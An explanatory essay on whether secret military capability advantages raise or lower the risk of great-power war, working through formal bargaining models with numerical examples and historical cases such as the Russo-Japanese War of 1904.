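# Whether secret capability advantages make great-power war more or less likely

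## Secret advantages and the puzzle of why states fight

A secret capability advantage is a military strength of one state that its rival does not know about or greatly underestimates. It can come from a hidden weapon, a broken cipher, a way of tracking the rival's submarines, or an unnoticed lead in advanced artificial intelligence. States keep these advantages secret partly because a surprised enemy fights worse. Such secrets may also make war more or less likely between great powers, the few states strong enough to fight one another on a large scale.

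Secret capability advantages could plausibly make war more or less likely. A rival that underestimates its opponent may push too hard and end up in a war it would have avoided had it known about the advantage. But a rival that learns of the advantage may attack early, while it still has a chance. Most scholarly versions of these arguments come from one simple model of bargaining before a war. Before turning to that model, it helps to distinguish between kinds of secrets.

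### Four kinds of secret

In the simplest case, the rival suspects nothing. For example, a state that still trusts a cipher its enemy has broken plans and negotiates as if that enemy were weaker than it is, and has no reason to hedge.

More often, the rival suspects an advantage but cannot tell how large it is. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, gives the example of China's guided-missile destroyers. Outsiders can see that the ships resemble American destroyers, but have no good way in peacetime to find out whether the ships would fight as well. Formal models of war usually assume this kind of uncertainty. The rival knows only that the other side's chance of winning lies between a low figure and a high one, and has to act on that.

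A state is sometimes unsure of its own secret capabilities. Holmes points out that a weapon kept so secret that nobody practises with it under realistic conditions is likely to disappoint in battle, and might not work at all. Secrecy within a government adds to the uncertainty. Green and Long (2017) report in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that even in classified American war games, many participants lack access to the most secret programmes. One wargamer called the stand-ins for these programmes "magic pixie dust", because players must trust that the capability exists and will perform. Davis (2021), in *War as an Internal Information Problem*, a preliminary draft, shows how such ignorance could cause a war by itself. In the model, an intelligence agency that leans towards war reports its own state's strength as high when it is only middling. The leader cannot tell the difference and may offer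 the other side too little, in which case the other side fights. Davis concedes that the set-up is artificial, since the opposing leader knows the first state's strength better than its own leader does.

A state can also pay to find out how strong it is, through secret exercises or weapons tests. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that may do this privately before it receives an offer. When learning is very expensive, the state does not learn, so both sides are equally uninformed and they settle. When learning costs little, the state always learns, and it fights if it turns out to be too strong for the offer. The risk of war is highest when the cost is intermediate, because the other side does not know whether its opponent is informed and may make an offer that suits an informed opponent but that an uninformed one will refuse.

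The last kind of secret is a clandestine capability, which works only, or mainly, while the rival does not know how it works. Green and Long contrast this with a new tank or missile, which still works after the enemy has heard of it. In International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an interview about their research, Long gave the example of a flaw in an adversary's software. Ordinary military secrets lose some of their value when they get out, but an exploit for that flaw may lose all of it, because the adversary can write and distribute a patch of a few lines of code.

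These kinds overlap. An attack on a rival's command network could be clandestine, wholly unsuspected and untested at once. Distinguishing them is still useful because they need different remedies. If a rival knows about a new missile but can't judge how capable it is, a public test may resolve the uncertainty with little loss to the state that owns it, whereas publicly demonstrating a software exploit may make it useless.

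States can also be uncertain about what their rivals know. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) distinguish between doubt about a rival's preferences or capabilities, faulty observation of what the rival does, and doubt about what the rival has seen or believes. A secret advantage mainly concerns capabilities, but doubt about the rival's beliefs arises as soon as the secret can leak. During the Cold War, a spy ring told the Soviet Union how well the United States could track Soviet missile submarines. By Long's account, the Americans took a while to work out what had happened, and in the meantime they relied on an advantage that was no longer secret.

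### The bargaining range

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a strip of territory that they can divide at any point. If they fight, A takes the whole prize with probability p, and B takes it with probability 1 − p. The war costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, measured on the same scale as the prize.

A's expected return from war is then

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA = p − cA,

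and A will refuse any peaceful share smaller than that. B expects 1 − p − cB from war, so the most B will let A have without a fight is what remains of the prize, p + cB. Every division that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB leaves both states better off than fighting would. This set of deals is the bargaining range.

Suppose the two sides are evenly matched, with p = 0.5, and war costs each of them 0.1. Each expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting, so any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than war. This range is 0.2 wide because fighting would destroy 0.2 in total. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon 1995), the article that made this model standard, gives an example with money in which two people can either divide $100 or each pay $20 for an even chance of winning it all. The gamble is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any division that leaves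 each of them more than $30.

The costs in the model, cA and cB, are relative to the stakes. If two states have little to gain from beating each other, these costs are large even when neither expects much damage. When the stakes are high, the same damage gives smaller values of cA and cB, so the range is narrower.

Slantchev (2014) derives two further, less obvious results in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes. First, an unfair initial division of territory does not by itself produce war. Suppose A holds 0.7 of the territory and B holds 0.3, and each expects 0.4 from fighting. B would rather fight than accept the current border, but A does better by giving up some land than by fighting to keep it all. Because the two war values always sum to less than 1, at most one state can prefer war to any given border. Second, a state certain to lose still has something to bargain with.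 If A is sure to win (p = 1) at a cost of 0.1, A nets 0.9 from the war, so B may be able to keep up to 0.1 by giving up the rest without a fight.

If A acquires a secret weapon that raises its true chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7, the range of peaceful deals moves up to between 0.6 and 0.8 and stays the same width. Peaceful deals are therefore still possible, but B does not know the range has moved and may offer too little. How much B risks by doing so is a separate calculation.

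The model assumes that the prize is divisible, that the states do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that each state acts as a single rational decision-maker. The last assumption leaves out leaders who profit from a war while others bear the burden. Fearon thinks such leaders matter a good deal in practice, but he sets them aside to see which explanations for war remain. The simple version also assumes that peace costs nothing. Slantchev notes that this is seldom true, since states must keep paying for the forces that uphold a settlement. If that burden is heavy enough, a war to remove the threat can look better than guarding against it indefinitely, and there may be no settlement that both states prefer to war.

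### Why costly war is a puzzle

Fearon's puzzle is why states fight if deals that both sides prefer to war nearly always exist. It shows that several familiar explanations of war are at least incomplete. The lack of a world government, a common explanation, does allow wars to happen, but it does not explain why two governments would reject a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. Each side's expectation that it will gain more from war than it loses is not a sufficient explanation either, because a state can expect a net gain from war and still prefer a settlement that gives it the same gain without the losses.

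Miscalculation looks like a better answer, but it explains a war only if something stops the better-informed side from correcting the other's mistake. In this account, one state underrates another's strength, or its resolve (how much loss it will accept over the matter in dispute), and demands too much. Fearon replies that governments can talk, and asks why German leaders in 1914 did not simply ask the British and the Russians what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia.

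Fearon's first main answer is that states have both private information about their own strength or resolve and incentives to misrepresent it. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning made little impression. The German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", since Russia would have had reason to talk that way whether or not it meant to fight. Fearon proves the general point in a version of the model where B can make any announcement it likes before A decides how much to demand. If some announcement led A to demand less, every type of B, weak or strong, would make it. A therefore learns nothing useful, and as long as A does not choose its demand at random, the demand and the risk of war are the same as if B had kept silent.

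A state that bluffs in this way exaggerates its strength, but a state with a secret advantage hides its strength because showing it would make it less useful in battle. Fearon's example is Japan before its war with Russia in 1904. Japanese leaders knew much more than the Russians did about how well their army could fight. They were willing to compromise, and a better-informed Russia might have conceded more. But the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. Fearon admitted that nobody had yet worked out the theory of this motive for hiding strength.

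*Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) argues that soldiers and statesmen have found many easy and credible ways to show what they have. During difficult negotiations in 1887, for example, Bismarck let the Russian ambassador see his secret treaty with Austria, and Russia accepted his terms. If revealing capabilities is often that easy, we need to explain why states keep them private before we can use private information to explain war. One explanation is that clandestine capabilities lose much of their value when revealed. A broken cipher is much less useful once its user knows it has been broken, whereas an alliance still stands after a rival has read the treaty. States may also create some of the uncertainty deliberately. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori 2008) models two states that begin with no private information, and each still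 has reason to keep the other guessing about how heavily it has armed, even though this uncertainty creates a risk of war.

Fearon doubted that hidden strength was often important. If it were, a government facing an unexpectedly stubborn opponent should sometimes conclude that the opponent is stronger than it had thought, and lower its estimate of its own chances. He knew of no clear instance of this in any crisis, though governments often revise their views of a rival's resolve. The lack of examples is evidence against the idea that rivals suspect hidden strength and keep reassessing it. It is weaker evidence about a capability the rival has never imagined, because a government will not read stubbornness as a sign of something it does not think possible.

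Fearon's second main answer is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it once it has grown stronger. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 0.5 to 0.8, with the same war costs as before. Today A can extract at most 0.6 without a fight, but later it will be able to extract 0.9. A may promise not to, but nobody can enforce the promise, and if B's expected decline is large enough, B does better to fight now. Such a preventive war can happen even when both states agree exactly on who is stronger and how that will change. In Fearon's account, B fears the peace it would have to accept later more than it fears an attack.

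Fearon also allows for a third explanation of war, that the prize cannot be divided, but he doubts that many disputes are like that. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that such cases are commitment problems too.

The effect of disclosing a secret advantage depends on which of the two main explanations for war applies. If private information is the obstacle to a settlement, disclosure should help, provided the holder can reveal the capability without losing too much of its advantage. If commitment is the obstacle, disclosure may do nothing, or may do harm by alerting the rival to its coming decline. Powell illustrates the limits of information with Britain in the 1930s. The British made concessions partly because they were deeply uncertain about Hitler's aims. After he occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, they grew more certain of his aims and concluded that they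 would rather fight him than satisfy him, so learning more about him made war more likely.

### Three questions about secrecy and war

Whether secrecy causes war is really three questions, which may have different answers: whether a secret advantage makes a crisis more likely, whether it makes a crisis more likely to end in war, and whether it makes a war last longer.

Conflict researchers treat the start of a dispute and its escalation as separate steps. Miller's *You Don't Need to Analyze International Conflict by Just Confrontation Onsets* describes the usual practice. Researchers first use yearly data on pairs of states to find what predicts a new confrontation, then examine those confrontations to find what predicts a severe one, with war commonly defined as at least 1,000 deaths. The separation matters for secret capabilities because strength that a rival can see may deter it from making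 a challenge at all. A study limited to crises would miss that effect, and its sample would be unrepresentative because it would include only states whose visible strength had failed to prevent a confrontation.

The bargaining model can also cover how long a war lasts. Reiter (2004), in *Exploring the Bargaining Model of War*, treats the start, conduct and end of a war as parts of a single bargaining process. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) apply a demanding standard from the historian Geoffrey Blainey, that a theory of why a war begins should also show how fighting ends it. They found that existing commitment-problem theories failed this standard. Explanations based on private information do better, because battle reveals who is strong, and once both sides know, they can settle.

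If fighting reveals each side's strength, long wars are hard to explain. Powell cites figures showing that 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, and that thirteen of them lasted at least three years. It is very unlikely that the armies in those thirteen were still learning basic facts about each other at the end. Hidden strength is therefore a more plausible explanation for why a war starts than for why it continues into a third or fourth year. The exception is a secret that stays hidden during the fighting, such as Ultra, Britain's reading of German ciphers in the Second World War.

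## How an unseen advantage leads a rival to offer too little

A state that suspects its opponent of hiding some strength can guard against war by conceding more than seems necessary. Whether it does so depends on how likely it thinks the hidden strength is and how much more it would have to concede. The state faces a risk-return trade-off. Any opponent would accept a generous offer, while a smaller one would leave the state with more but lead a strong opponent to fight.

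### B's gamble

Suppose again that A and B dispute a prize worth 1 and that war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A is either weak, with a 0.5 chance of winning, or strong, with a 0.8 chance because of a secret weapon. A knows which it is, but B knows only that A is strong with probability q. B makes one offer, and A either takes it or fights.

A weak A expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from war, so it accepts any share of 0.4 or more. A strong A expects 0.7 and accepts nothing less. B therefore has only two offers worth considering, 0.4 and 0.7, because anything in between gives a weak A more than it needs and is still too little for a strong A.

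If B offers 0.7, A accepts in either case and B keeps 0.3. If B offers 0.4, a weak A accepts and B keeps 0.6, but a strong A fights, and B can expect only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. On average the low offer brings B

0.6 × (1 − q) + 0.1 × q = 0.6 − 0.5q,

which is more than 0.3 whenever q is below 0.6. With pH and pL for A's chances of winning when strong and when weak, the general rule is that B makes the low offer when

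q < (pH − pL) / (pH − pL + cA + cB).

B gets 0.3 more from the low offer than from the safe one if A is weak (pH − pL), but 0.2 less if A is strong, because the low offer then leads to a war that destroys that much (cA + cB). The expected gain and loss are equal when q, the probability that A is strong, is 0.6.

| Probability that A is strong (q) | B's average return from offering 0.4 | B's return from offering 0.7 | B's choice | Chance of war | Chance of war if A is strong |
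|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.575 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 5% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 30% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0% | 0% |

If B could see A's strength, it would offer 0.7 to a strong A and 0.4 to a weak one, and there would be no war. The secret therefore causes the wars in the table. As B becomes more suspicious that A is strong, the overall chance of war climbs to almost 60%, then drops to zero once B decides to offer 0.7 whether A is strong or weak, so the danger does not simply grow with secrecy.

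The last two columns measure different things. At q = 0.05, few such crises would lead to war because few opponents have a secret weapon, but a state that has one would end up at war every time. The figures also depend on B's suspicions being right on average. If B puts the probability at 0.05 when it is really 0.5, B still makes the low offer, and war follows half the time.

The threshold rises with the size of the hidden advantage and falls with the cost of war. If the weapon raised A's chance of winning only to 0.6, B would gamble only when q was below one third. Tripling each side's war costs to 0.3 instead would have the same effect. If war cost each side just 0.02, B would gamble whenever q was below about 0.88. Large hidden advantages are therefore most dangerous when the expected costs of war are low relative to the stakes.

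The sudden jump to peace at 0.6 occurs because the example allows A only two levels of strength. If A's chance of winning were equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 0.8, B's best offer would be 0.6, and A would reject it one time in three. Fearon derived the trade-off for a similar continuous range, but with uncertainty about the opponent's war costs. He found that the best demand carries some risk of war unless war would be too costly for the state making it.

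### Why A cannot just say that it is strong

When q is 0.05, a strong A could avoid war by convincing B of its strength. But a weak A would gain 0.3 if B believed the same announcement, so B has no reason to believe it. Game theorists call statements that can be made without penalty "cheap talk".

A signal is credible if a weak A would not want to send it. Fearon lists five common ways for a state to back its words: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops abroad, and making promises at home that would be politically damaging to break. But a signal that reduced both types' payoffs equally would not work. It would have to reduce them by at least 0.3 to deter a weak A from sending it, and a strong A that gave up 0.3 to get an offer of 0.7 would be left with 0.4, less than the 0.7 it could get by fighting.

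Sending the signal must therefore hurt a weak A much more than a strong one. Running a risk of war meets this condition, since a strong A expects 0.7 from war and a weak A only 0.4. This is why Fearon warns that costly signals can make war more likely. He adds that a rising state may seek a war to show that it is stronger than others realise.

Most of these signals were meant to show resolve rather than capability. Suppose A mobilises and B concludes that A is determined, but still thinks A has only a 0.5 chance of winning. B then expects 0.4 from war and will not settle for the 0.3 that a strong A would leave it. B would also take a demand for 0.7 as a bluff, because even an A that cared nothing about its losses would expect only 0.5 from such a war. To get 0.7, A has to convince B about the weapon itself.

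Demonstrating the weapon would prove that A is strong, because a weak A has nothing to demonstrate, but B might then find a countermeasure. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) argues that a strong A may prefer to look weak because it gains from surprise if war comes. A also has little to gain from being honest in the one-offer version, because a strong A ends up with 0.7 whether B concedes that much or fights. The whole 0.2 that war destroys comes out of B's share.

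### When the informed side makes the demand

Now A makes the demand and B chooses whether to accept it or fight. B expects 0.4 from fighting a weak A and 0.1 from fighting a strong one, so if B knew A's strength, a weak A could demand 0.6 and a strong A 0.9.

When B does not know A's strength, it cannot always grant 0.9, because a weak A would then demand 0.9 as well. In one equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour from which neither side gains by departing), B answers a demand for 0.9 by fighting 60% of the time. A weak A that bluffed would then get 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6 on average, no more than it gets by demanding 0.6. A strong A gets 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.78, so it still makes the large demand. B can now infer A's strength from the demand, but only because making the large demand carries a 60% risk of war.

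Letting A go first therefore makes war less likely in some cases and more likely in others. When B thinks hidden strength unlikely, the chance of war with a strong A falls from 100% to 60%. At q = 0.7, B's own offer would have kept the peace, but this equilibrium gives a 42% chance of war. Going first doesn't help A if B has never imagined the weapon, because B will then treat the demand for 0.9 as a weak state's bluff.

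*How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2024) describes a real case of a demand that carried information. In 1859 Austria demanded that Piedmont, which was encouraging revolts in Austria's Italian provinces, demobilise. Austria rejected a compromise under which it would also have pulled its own troops back from the border. From this refusal, made through private diplomatic channels, the British ambassador learned something about Austria's resolve, meaning when it would fight, and he gave up hope of a compromise. A similar refusal from a state with a secret weapon would be harder to read, for the reason given above.

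Whether a state offers its opponent a payment for peace or requests one can matter too. *Peace Through Side Payments* (Lu, Lu and Riis, 2021) compares the two when the size of the proposal may reveal what the proposer knows. Many different offers can bring peace, but only a request for one particular amount can guarantee it.

### Counteroffers

The assumption of a single offer matters less than one might expect, even though real negotiators can reply. In *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, Fey and Kenkel (2019) consider disputes in which one side has private information, chance plays no further part once bargaining begins, and neither side randomises its moves. They show that however many proposals the two sides exchange, the outcome is the same as that of some take-it-or-leave-it offer. All types of the informed state that settle must receive the same terms, because otherwise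 those with worse terms would copy the behaviour of those with better ones. Types too strong to accept those terms fight. In the example, a strong A could answer B's 0.4 with a counteroffer of 0.7, but a weak A could do so just as easily.

The equivalent offer may differ from the one B would have chosen, so some procedures lead to war less often than others. But if B can pick the procedure, it can do no better than an ultimatum. Keeping a better offer in reserve would not help B either. If A expected B to raise its offer after a refusal, A would refuse even when weak, and B would learn nothing from the refusal.

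Fey and Kenkel also studied 406 international crises between 1918 and 2007 and found no sign that ultimata made war more likely. This is consistent with their theory but only weak evidence for it, because states choose when to issue an ultimatum. A more serious problem with applying the theory to secret weapons is that it assumes the course of the bargaining does not affect how well each side would fight. That rules out surprise attack, which may be how a state would want to use a weapon its rival does not know about.

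Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, are more hopeful that counteroffers can prevent war. In their model, either side can go to war at any point, but each keeps what it already holds while talks continue, so delay wastes nothing. If the state that wants change is patient enough, there are equilibria in which it answers a poor offer with a counteroffer that the other side accepts, and war never happens. They point to the Agadir crisis of 1911, when Germany first demanded all of the French Congo in return for accepting a French protectorate over Morocco, then settled peacefully for much less.

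Leventoğlu and Tarar find that their model also has equilibria with a risk of war, however patient the states are. They think the peaceful equilibria are more plausible when both kinds exist, and conclude that private information leads to war only when something also makes a state impatient. For example, a leader may expect to lose office soon, messages may travel slowly, or the other side may be mobilising during the talks. A secret advantage could itself make its owner impatient, if the owner fears that the rival will discover it before the talks end.

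### Uncertainty about strength is harder to settle

Leventoğlu and Tarar's peaceful result is for uncertainty about the costs of war. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, prove that uncertainty about strength is a different problem, without assuming any particular bargaining procedure. By a theorem called the revelation principle, any outcome of a bargaining procedure could also be produced by a much simpler one, in which each state reports what it privately knows, a fixed rule turns the reports into a deal or a war, and neither state gains by lying. If no such simple procedure can guarantee peace, then no procedure can. The main condition is that either state may always fight instead of accepting a deal.

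Suppose first that both sides know A has a 0.5 chance of winning, and B is unsure only about A's costs. An arbitrator could propose an even split. Since war costs each side something, each expects less than 0.5 from fighting, so both would accept. Some procedure can therefore always keep the peace. But a resolved state gets no credit for its resolve under these terms. Fey and Ramsay show that more resolved states can expect to do better than less resolved ones only where there is some risk of war.

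An even split does not work when A's strength is the secret, because a strong A wants 0.7. To guarantee peace, the deal must give A 0.7 on average whether it is weak or strong, since a weak A can imitate a strong one. That leaves B with 0.3, but B expects 0.4 − 0.3q from war. When q is 0.05, this is 0.385, so B would rather fight. B's expected return from war falls to 0.3 only when q reaches one third.

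In the example, no mediator, summit or series of counteroffers can guarantee peace when q is below one third. Between one third and 0.6, an arbitrator could keep the peace by proposing 0.7, but war happens because B sets the terms and prefers to gamble. Above 0.6, B makes the safe offer unprompted. War is rare overall when the rival hardly suspects an advantage, but diplomacy cannot rule it out.

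When only one side has private information, Fey and Ramsay show that no procedure can guarantee peace if the combined costs of war are smaller than the gap between the informed state's greatest possible chance of winning and the average chance its rival assigns it. An outside power could still make peace possible with a subsidy. At q = 0.05, a strong A needs 0.7 and B needs 0.385, so the outsider would have to add 0.085 to a prize worth 1. Higher war costs can also make peace possible. If they total 0.3 or more in this example, some procedure can keep the peace whatever the value of q. Great powers that expect a ruinous war over a modest stake may well be in that position.

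Fey and Ramsay illustrate uncertainty about strength with the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself, but they did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

The two kinds of uncertainty also have different effects in Gibilisco and colleagues' model, where a state can spend resources to learn its own strength. In the model, more uncertainty about relative strength always makes war more likely, but more uncertainty about the costs of war can make it less likely. This is because a state that discovers war would be more costly than it thought may accept a poor offer it would otherwise have refused.

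### Disputes that never become wars

All these calculations begin with a dispute in which one side must accept the other's terms or fight. Suppose instead that A and B already hold half the prize each and neither has to propose anything. At q = 0.05, a weak A expects 0.4 from war and B expects 0.385, so both prefer to keep their 0.5. Only a strong A would gain by fighting, and only if it wants B's half badly enough. If A valued the prize so little that its losses from war would equal 0.35 of the prize's value, even a strong A would expect only 0.45 and would not attack, so a secret advantage may never cause a crisis if the state that has it is satisfied with what it holds.

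The calculations also assume that A can only accept the offer or go to war. But states can impose sanctions, support rebels or launch cyberattacks. Kenkel and Schram (2023), in *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options*, find that when such options are available, a state that privately expects more from war may be less likely to end up in one. So the simple model's result that a hidden advantage never lowers its owner's chance of war does not always hold when A has these options.

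## False optimism about relative strength before wars

In the calculations above, B makes a low offer because it thinks A is probably weak. The two sides may also disagree so much about who would win that no division of the prize looks acceptable to both. Fearon quotes the historian Geoffrey Blainey's thesis that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". The weaker government can give way and avoid a war if both know which of them is weaker, but if they disagree, fighting may be the only test of strength that both will believe.

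Blainey counted seven factors in a state's strength, according to a Hoover Institution review of his book. They included military force, the likely behaviour of outside powers, unity at home, the ability to pay for a war and memories of the last one. Outsiders can observe much of this, so two states can disagree about their relative strength even when neither is hiding a weapon.

In *Causes of War*, Van Evera went further and claimed that at least some false optimism about relative military power preceded every major war since 1740. A government that expects to win enters wars it would otherwise avoid. It also takes more risks in a crisis, because it assumes that a weaker opponent must be bluffing. In October 1950, China's foreign minister warned that China would intervene in the Korean War. The American commander, Douglas MacArthur, dismissed this as "just blackmail" because he thought the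 Chinese must know how much stronger his forces were. Chinese armies soon routed those forces.

Van Evera considers false optimism nearly necessary for war, though he allows that governments occasionally fight for honour when they expect to lose. False pessimism can also lead to war, for instance when a state attacks early because it exaggerates its decline, but he thinks it more often makes states cautious.

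### When no deal is left

Slantchev's lecture notes give the exact condition for a disagreement to rule out every deal. Let qA be A's belief that A is strong, and qB be B's belief that A is strong. A then puts its own chance of winning at pL + qA(pH − pL), while B puts A's chance at pL + qB(pH − pL). A will not accept less than its own estimate minus cA, and B will not concede more than its estimate plus cB. No division satisfies both when A's minimum is above B's maximum, which simplifies to

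(qA − qB)(pH − pL) > cA + cB.

Suppose again that a secret weapon raises A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8 and that war costs each side 0.1. A knows about the weapon, so qA is 1. If B puts the probability that A is strong at only 0.1, the left side is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, which is more than the total costs of 0.2. A insists on at least 0.7, but B puts A's chance of winning at 0.53 and will concede at most 0.63. If B instead puts the probability that A is strong at 0.4, the left side falls to 0.18 and B will concede up to 0.72, which leaves a narrow range of deals that both sides prefer to war.

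Both examples involve mutual optimism: the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one (1.27 and 1.18). Mutual optimism therefore rules out a deal only when the total exceeds one by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Mutual optimism also doesn't require both sides to expect victory. When B's belief is 0.1, B gives itself a 0.47 chance of winning and still refuses A's minimum terms.

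A secret advantage has to be large to have this effect. The two beliefs can differ by at most 1, so a weapon that changes A's chance of winning by less than the total costs of war cannot rule out every deal. With costs of 0.2, a weapon that raised A's chance from 0.5 to 0.65 would not be enough. The rival also has to be fairly unsuspicious. In the example, deals disappear only when qB is below one third, the same level below which no mediator could guarantee peace. When qB is between one third and 0.6, a deal exists, but B gambles on a low offer, which can still lead to war.

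### Should a confident state think again?

Mutual optimism before a war is puzzling if both states are rational. Each knows that there is only one true probability that a given side will win, so a state that sees its rival ready to fight should wonder what the rival knows that it doesn't.

In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) turned this idea into a theorem, which they illustrate with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. Suppose Alice rolls a 4, which beats three of Bob's six possible numbers and loses to only two. But Bob reasons in the same way and will agree to play only if he has at least a 4, so the best Alice can hope for is a tie. She should refuse, and so should Bob if he has a 4. But if neither plays with a 4, a 5 can do no better than tie either. That leaves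 each willing to play only with a 6, and since they would then always tie and still pay the fee, nobody plays.

Fey and Ramsay prove that mutual optimism cannot cause war if war happens only when both sides stand firm, and if either side can instead choose a settlement whose terms do not depend on how the two behaved during the crisis. Under these conditions, each state should treat the other's willingness to fight as evidence against its own estimate of their relative strength.

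Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that the result comes from these assumptions and has nothing to do with optimism. They give an example without any secrets. Each side has an even chance of winning and would lose 0.25 by fighting, so war is worth 0.25 to each. The available settlement gives one side 0.8 and the other 0.2. The side with 0.2 would rather fight, but in Fey and Ramsay's set-up the other side can prevent the attack simply by choosing the settlement.

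Slantchev and Tarar also model a "hotline" that lets a satisfied state resume talks even after its opponent has decided to attack. War never happens in this model, but the satisfied state never concedes anything, however strong its opponent is. A dissatisfied state can extract concessions only if the satisfied state cannot keep postponing the war.

Crises also differ from the dice game because states can bluff. Alice has no reason to agree to play with a low roll, so her agreement is good evidence of a high one. But a weak state may bluff, so its rival learns less from a show of readiness.

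A state learns more about its rival's strength when the rival refuses an offer, though perhaps not enough to make peace. In another of Slantchev and Tarar's examples, A's chance of winning is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and war costs each side 0.1. B assigns a probability of 0.3 to the strongest type of A and one third to the middle type. B's best opening offer is one that only the weakest type would accept. If A refuses, B can rule out the weakest type, and the probability it assigns to the strongest rises to about 0.47. But that probability would have to exceed 0.56 before B preferred an offer that guaranteed peace. If B could make a second offer, it would therefore still choose one that the strongest type would reject.

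Fey and Ramsay object in a draft response, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), that only one side in Slantchev and Tarar's main model has private information. The other side is "optimistic" only in the sense that it expects the informed side to accept a low offer. Fey and Ramsay argue that one-sided optimism is enough to create a risk of war when either side can start one. They compare mutual optimism to the presence of both students in an office they share. If the light is sometimes on when only one student is there, the presence of both cannot explain why it is on.

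*Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay 2019) gives an example with an unproven new weapon. Each state is equally likely to have the weapon, only a defence against it, or neither, and knows only its own position. A state with the weapon has a 0.9 chance of beating a state with neither, but only a 0.3 chance against a state with the defence. All other contests are even. Peace gives each side half the prize, and each side's losses from war are worth less than 0.067 of the prize.

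Given only its own information, a state with the weapon expects to win about 57% of the time, and so does a state with the defence. Both are therefore optimistic, but only states with the weapon attack. The defence is useful only against an opponent that has the weapon, and that opponent will start a war anyway. Against anyone else, a state with the defence would suffer the losses of war for an even chance of winning what it could have had by staying at peace. Two states with the defence are therefore both optimistic but do not fight. A state with the weapon attacks a state with neither, even though the victim is pessimistic about its chances.

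Slantchev and Tarar have the stronger argument about the 2007 theorem. A real government cannot call off a war just by deciding to settle, because it has to offer terms that the other side will accept. But Fey and Ramsay's later work usefully corrects Blainey. A secret advantage can lead to war even when the two governments are not both confident, as long as one state is stronger than it looks and its rival will not offer enough. The lesson of the dice game also holds in a weaker form. An opponent's stubbornness is some evidence of strength, and a government is mistaken to ignore it, but the evidence is poor when weak states often bluff.

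Two rational states can also both hope to win a war, for different reasons, even when they agree about which of them is stronger. *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs 2024), a draft paper, models a strong state that makes a harsh offer in the hope that its opponent will collapse in the first battle. The weaker state refuses because it hopes to survive that battle and then find that the stronger one has little willingness to fight a long war. Debs applies the model to the war between Japan and the United States from 1941 to 1945.

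### Where the optimism comes from

False optimism can come from a real secret, but leaders may also believe their own nationalist rhetoric about their soldiers' courage. Or analysts in two countries may study the same weapons and tactics and reach different conclusions because war is complicated. Fearon accepts only the secret as a fully rational explanation, since rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. He points out that Blainey's account is not rationalist by that standard, because Blainey blamed moods that had no basis in fact.

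The source of a rival's false optimism affects what disclosure can do. Revealing a secret weapon may change the mind of a rival that is too confident because it does not know about the weapon, but it may not sway one that thinks its enemy's soldiers are cowards.

The political scientist Dominic Johnson argues in *Overconfidence and War* (2004) that mentally healthy people tend to have "positive illusions" about their abilities and prospects, and that leaders bring these illusions to decisions about war. In wargame experiments that Johnson and colleagues published in 2006, players overestimated how well they would do, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. This is direct evidence of a link between overconfidence and aggression, but the players were volunteers who, unlike national leaders, had no generals or intelligence agencies to correct them.

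A government's own institutions can also make false optimism worse. In his lecture notes *What Were They Thinking?*, Van Evera observes that armed forces often have a monopoly on military information and may use it to persuade civilians that conquest is easy. He adds that large organisations tend to suppress their own evaluation units. A government can therefore misjudge a war even if its rival hides nothing.

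Secrecy can also make prejudice harder to correct. Van Evera argues that states guard military information more closely when they think attack is easier than defence, and that they may pretend to be weak when striking first would give them an advantage. Their rivals then have less evidence against what they already wanted to believe.

### Russia and Japan in 1904

The Russo-Japanese war is the most likely of the three cases here to have been caused by hidden strength. Fearon used Japan as his example of a state that could not safely reveal how strong it was.

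But in Van Evera's evidence, Russian optimism looks more like contempt than a reasonable guess based on limited information. The war minister, Aleksei Kuropatkin, promised the tsar a campaign that would end with a landing in Japan and the capture of its emperor. He thought the Japanese were unprepared and "only putting on airs". A member of the general staff predicted that Russian soldiers would only have to throw their caps at the enemy to make him run.

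Secrecy and contempt probably both contributed to Russia's error. Japan's real strength was partly hidden, so the Russians could misjudge it, and their contempt made them less likely to suspect that they had. In the model's terms, qB was close to zero. It is hard to know whether a Japanese demonstration would have raised it. Kuropatkin had already dismissed Japan's threats, but a weak state can make threats much more easily than it can stage a convincing display of military skill.

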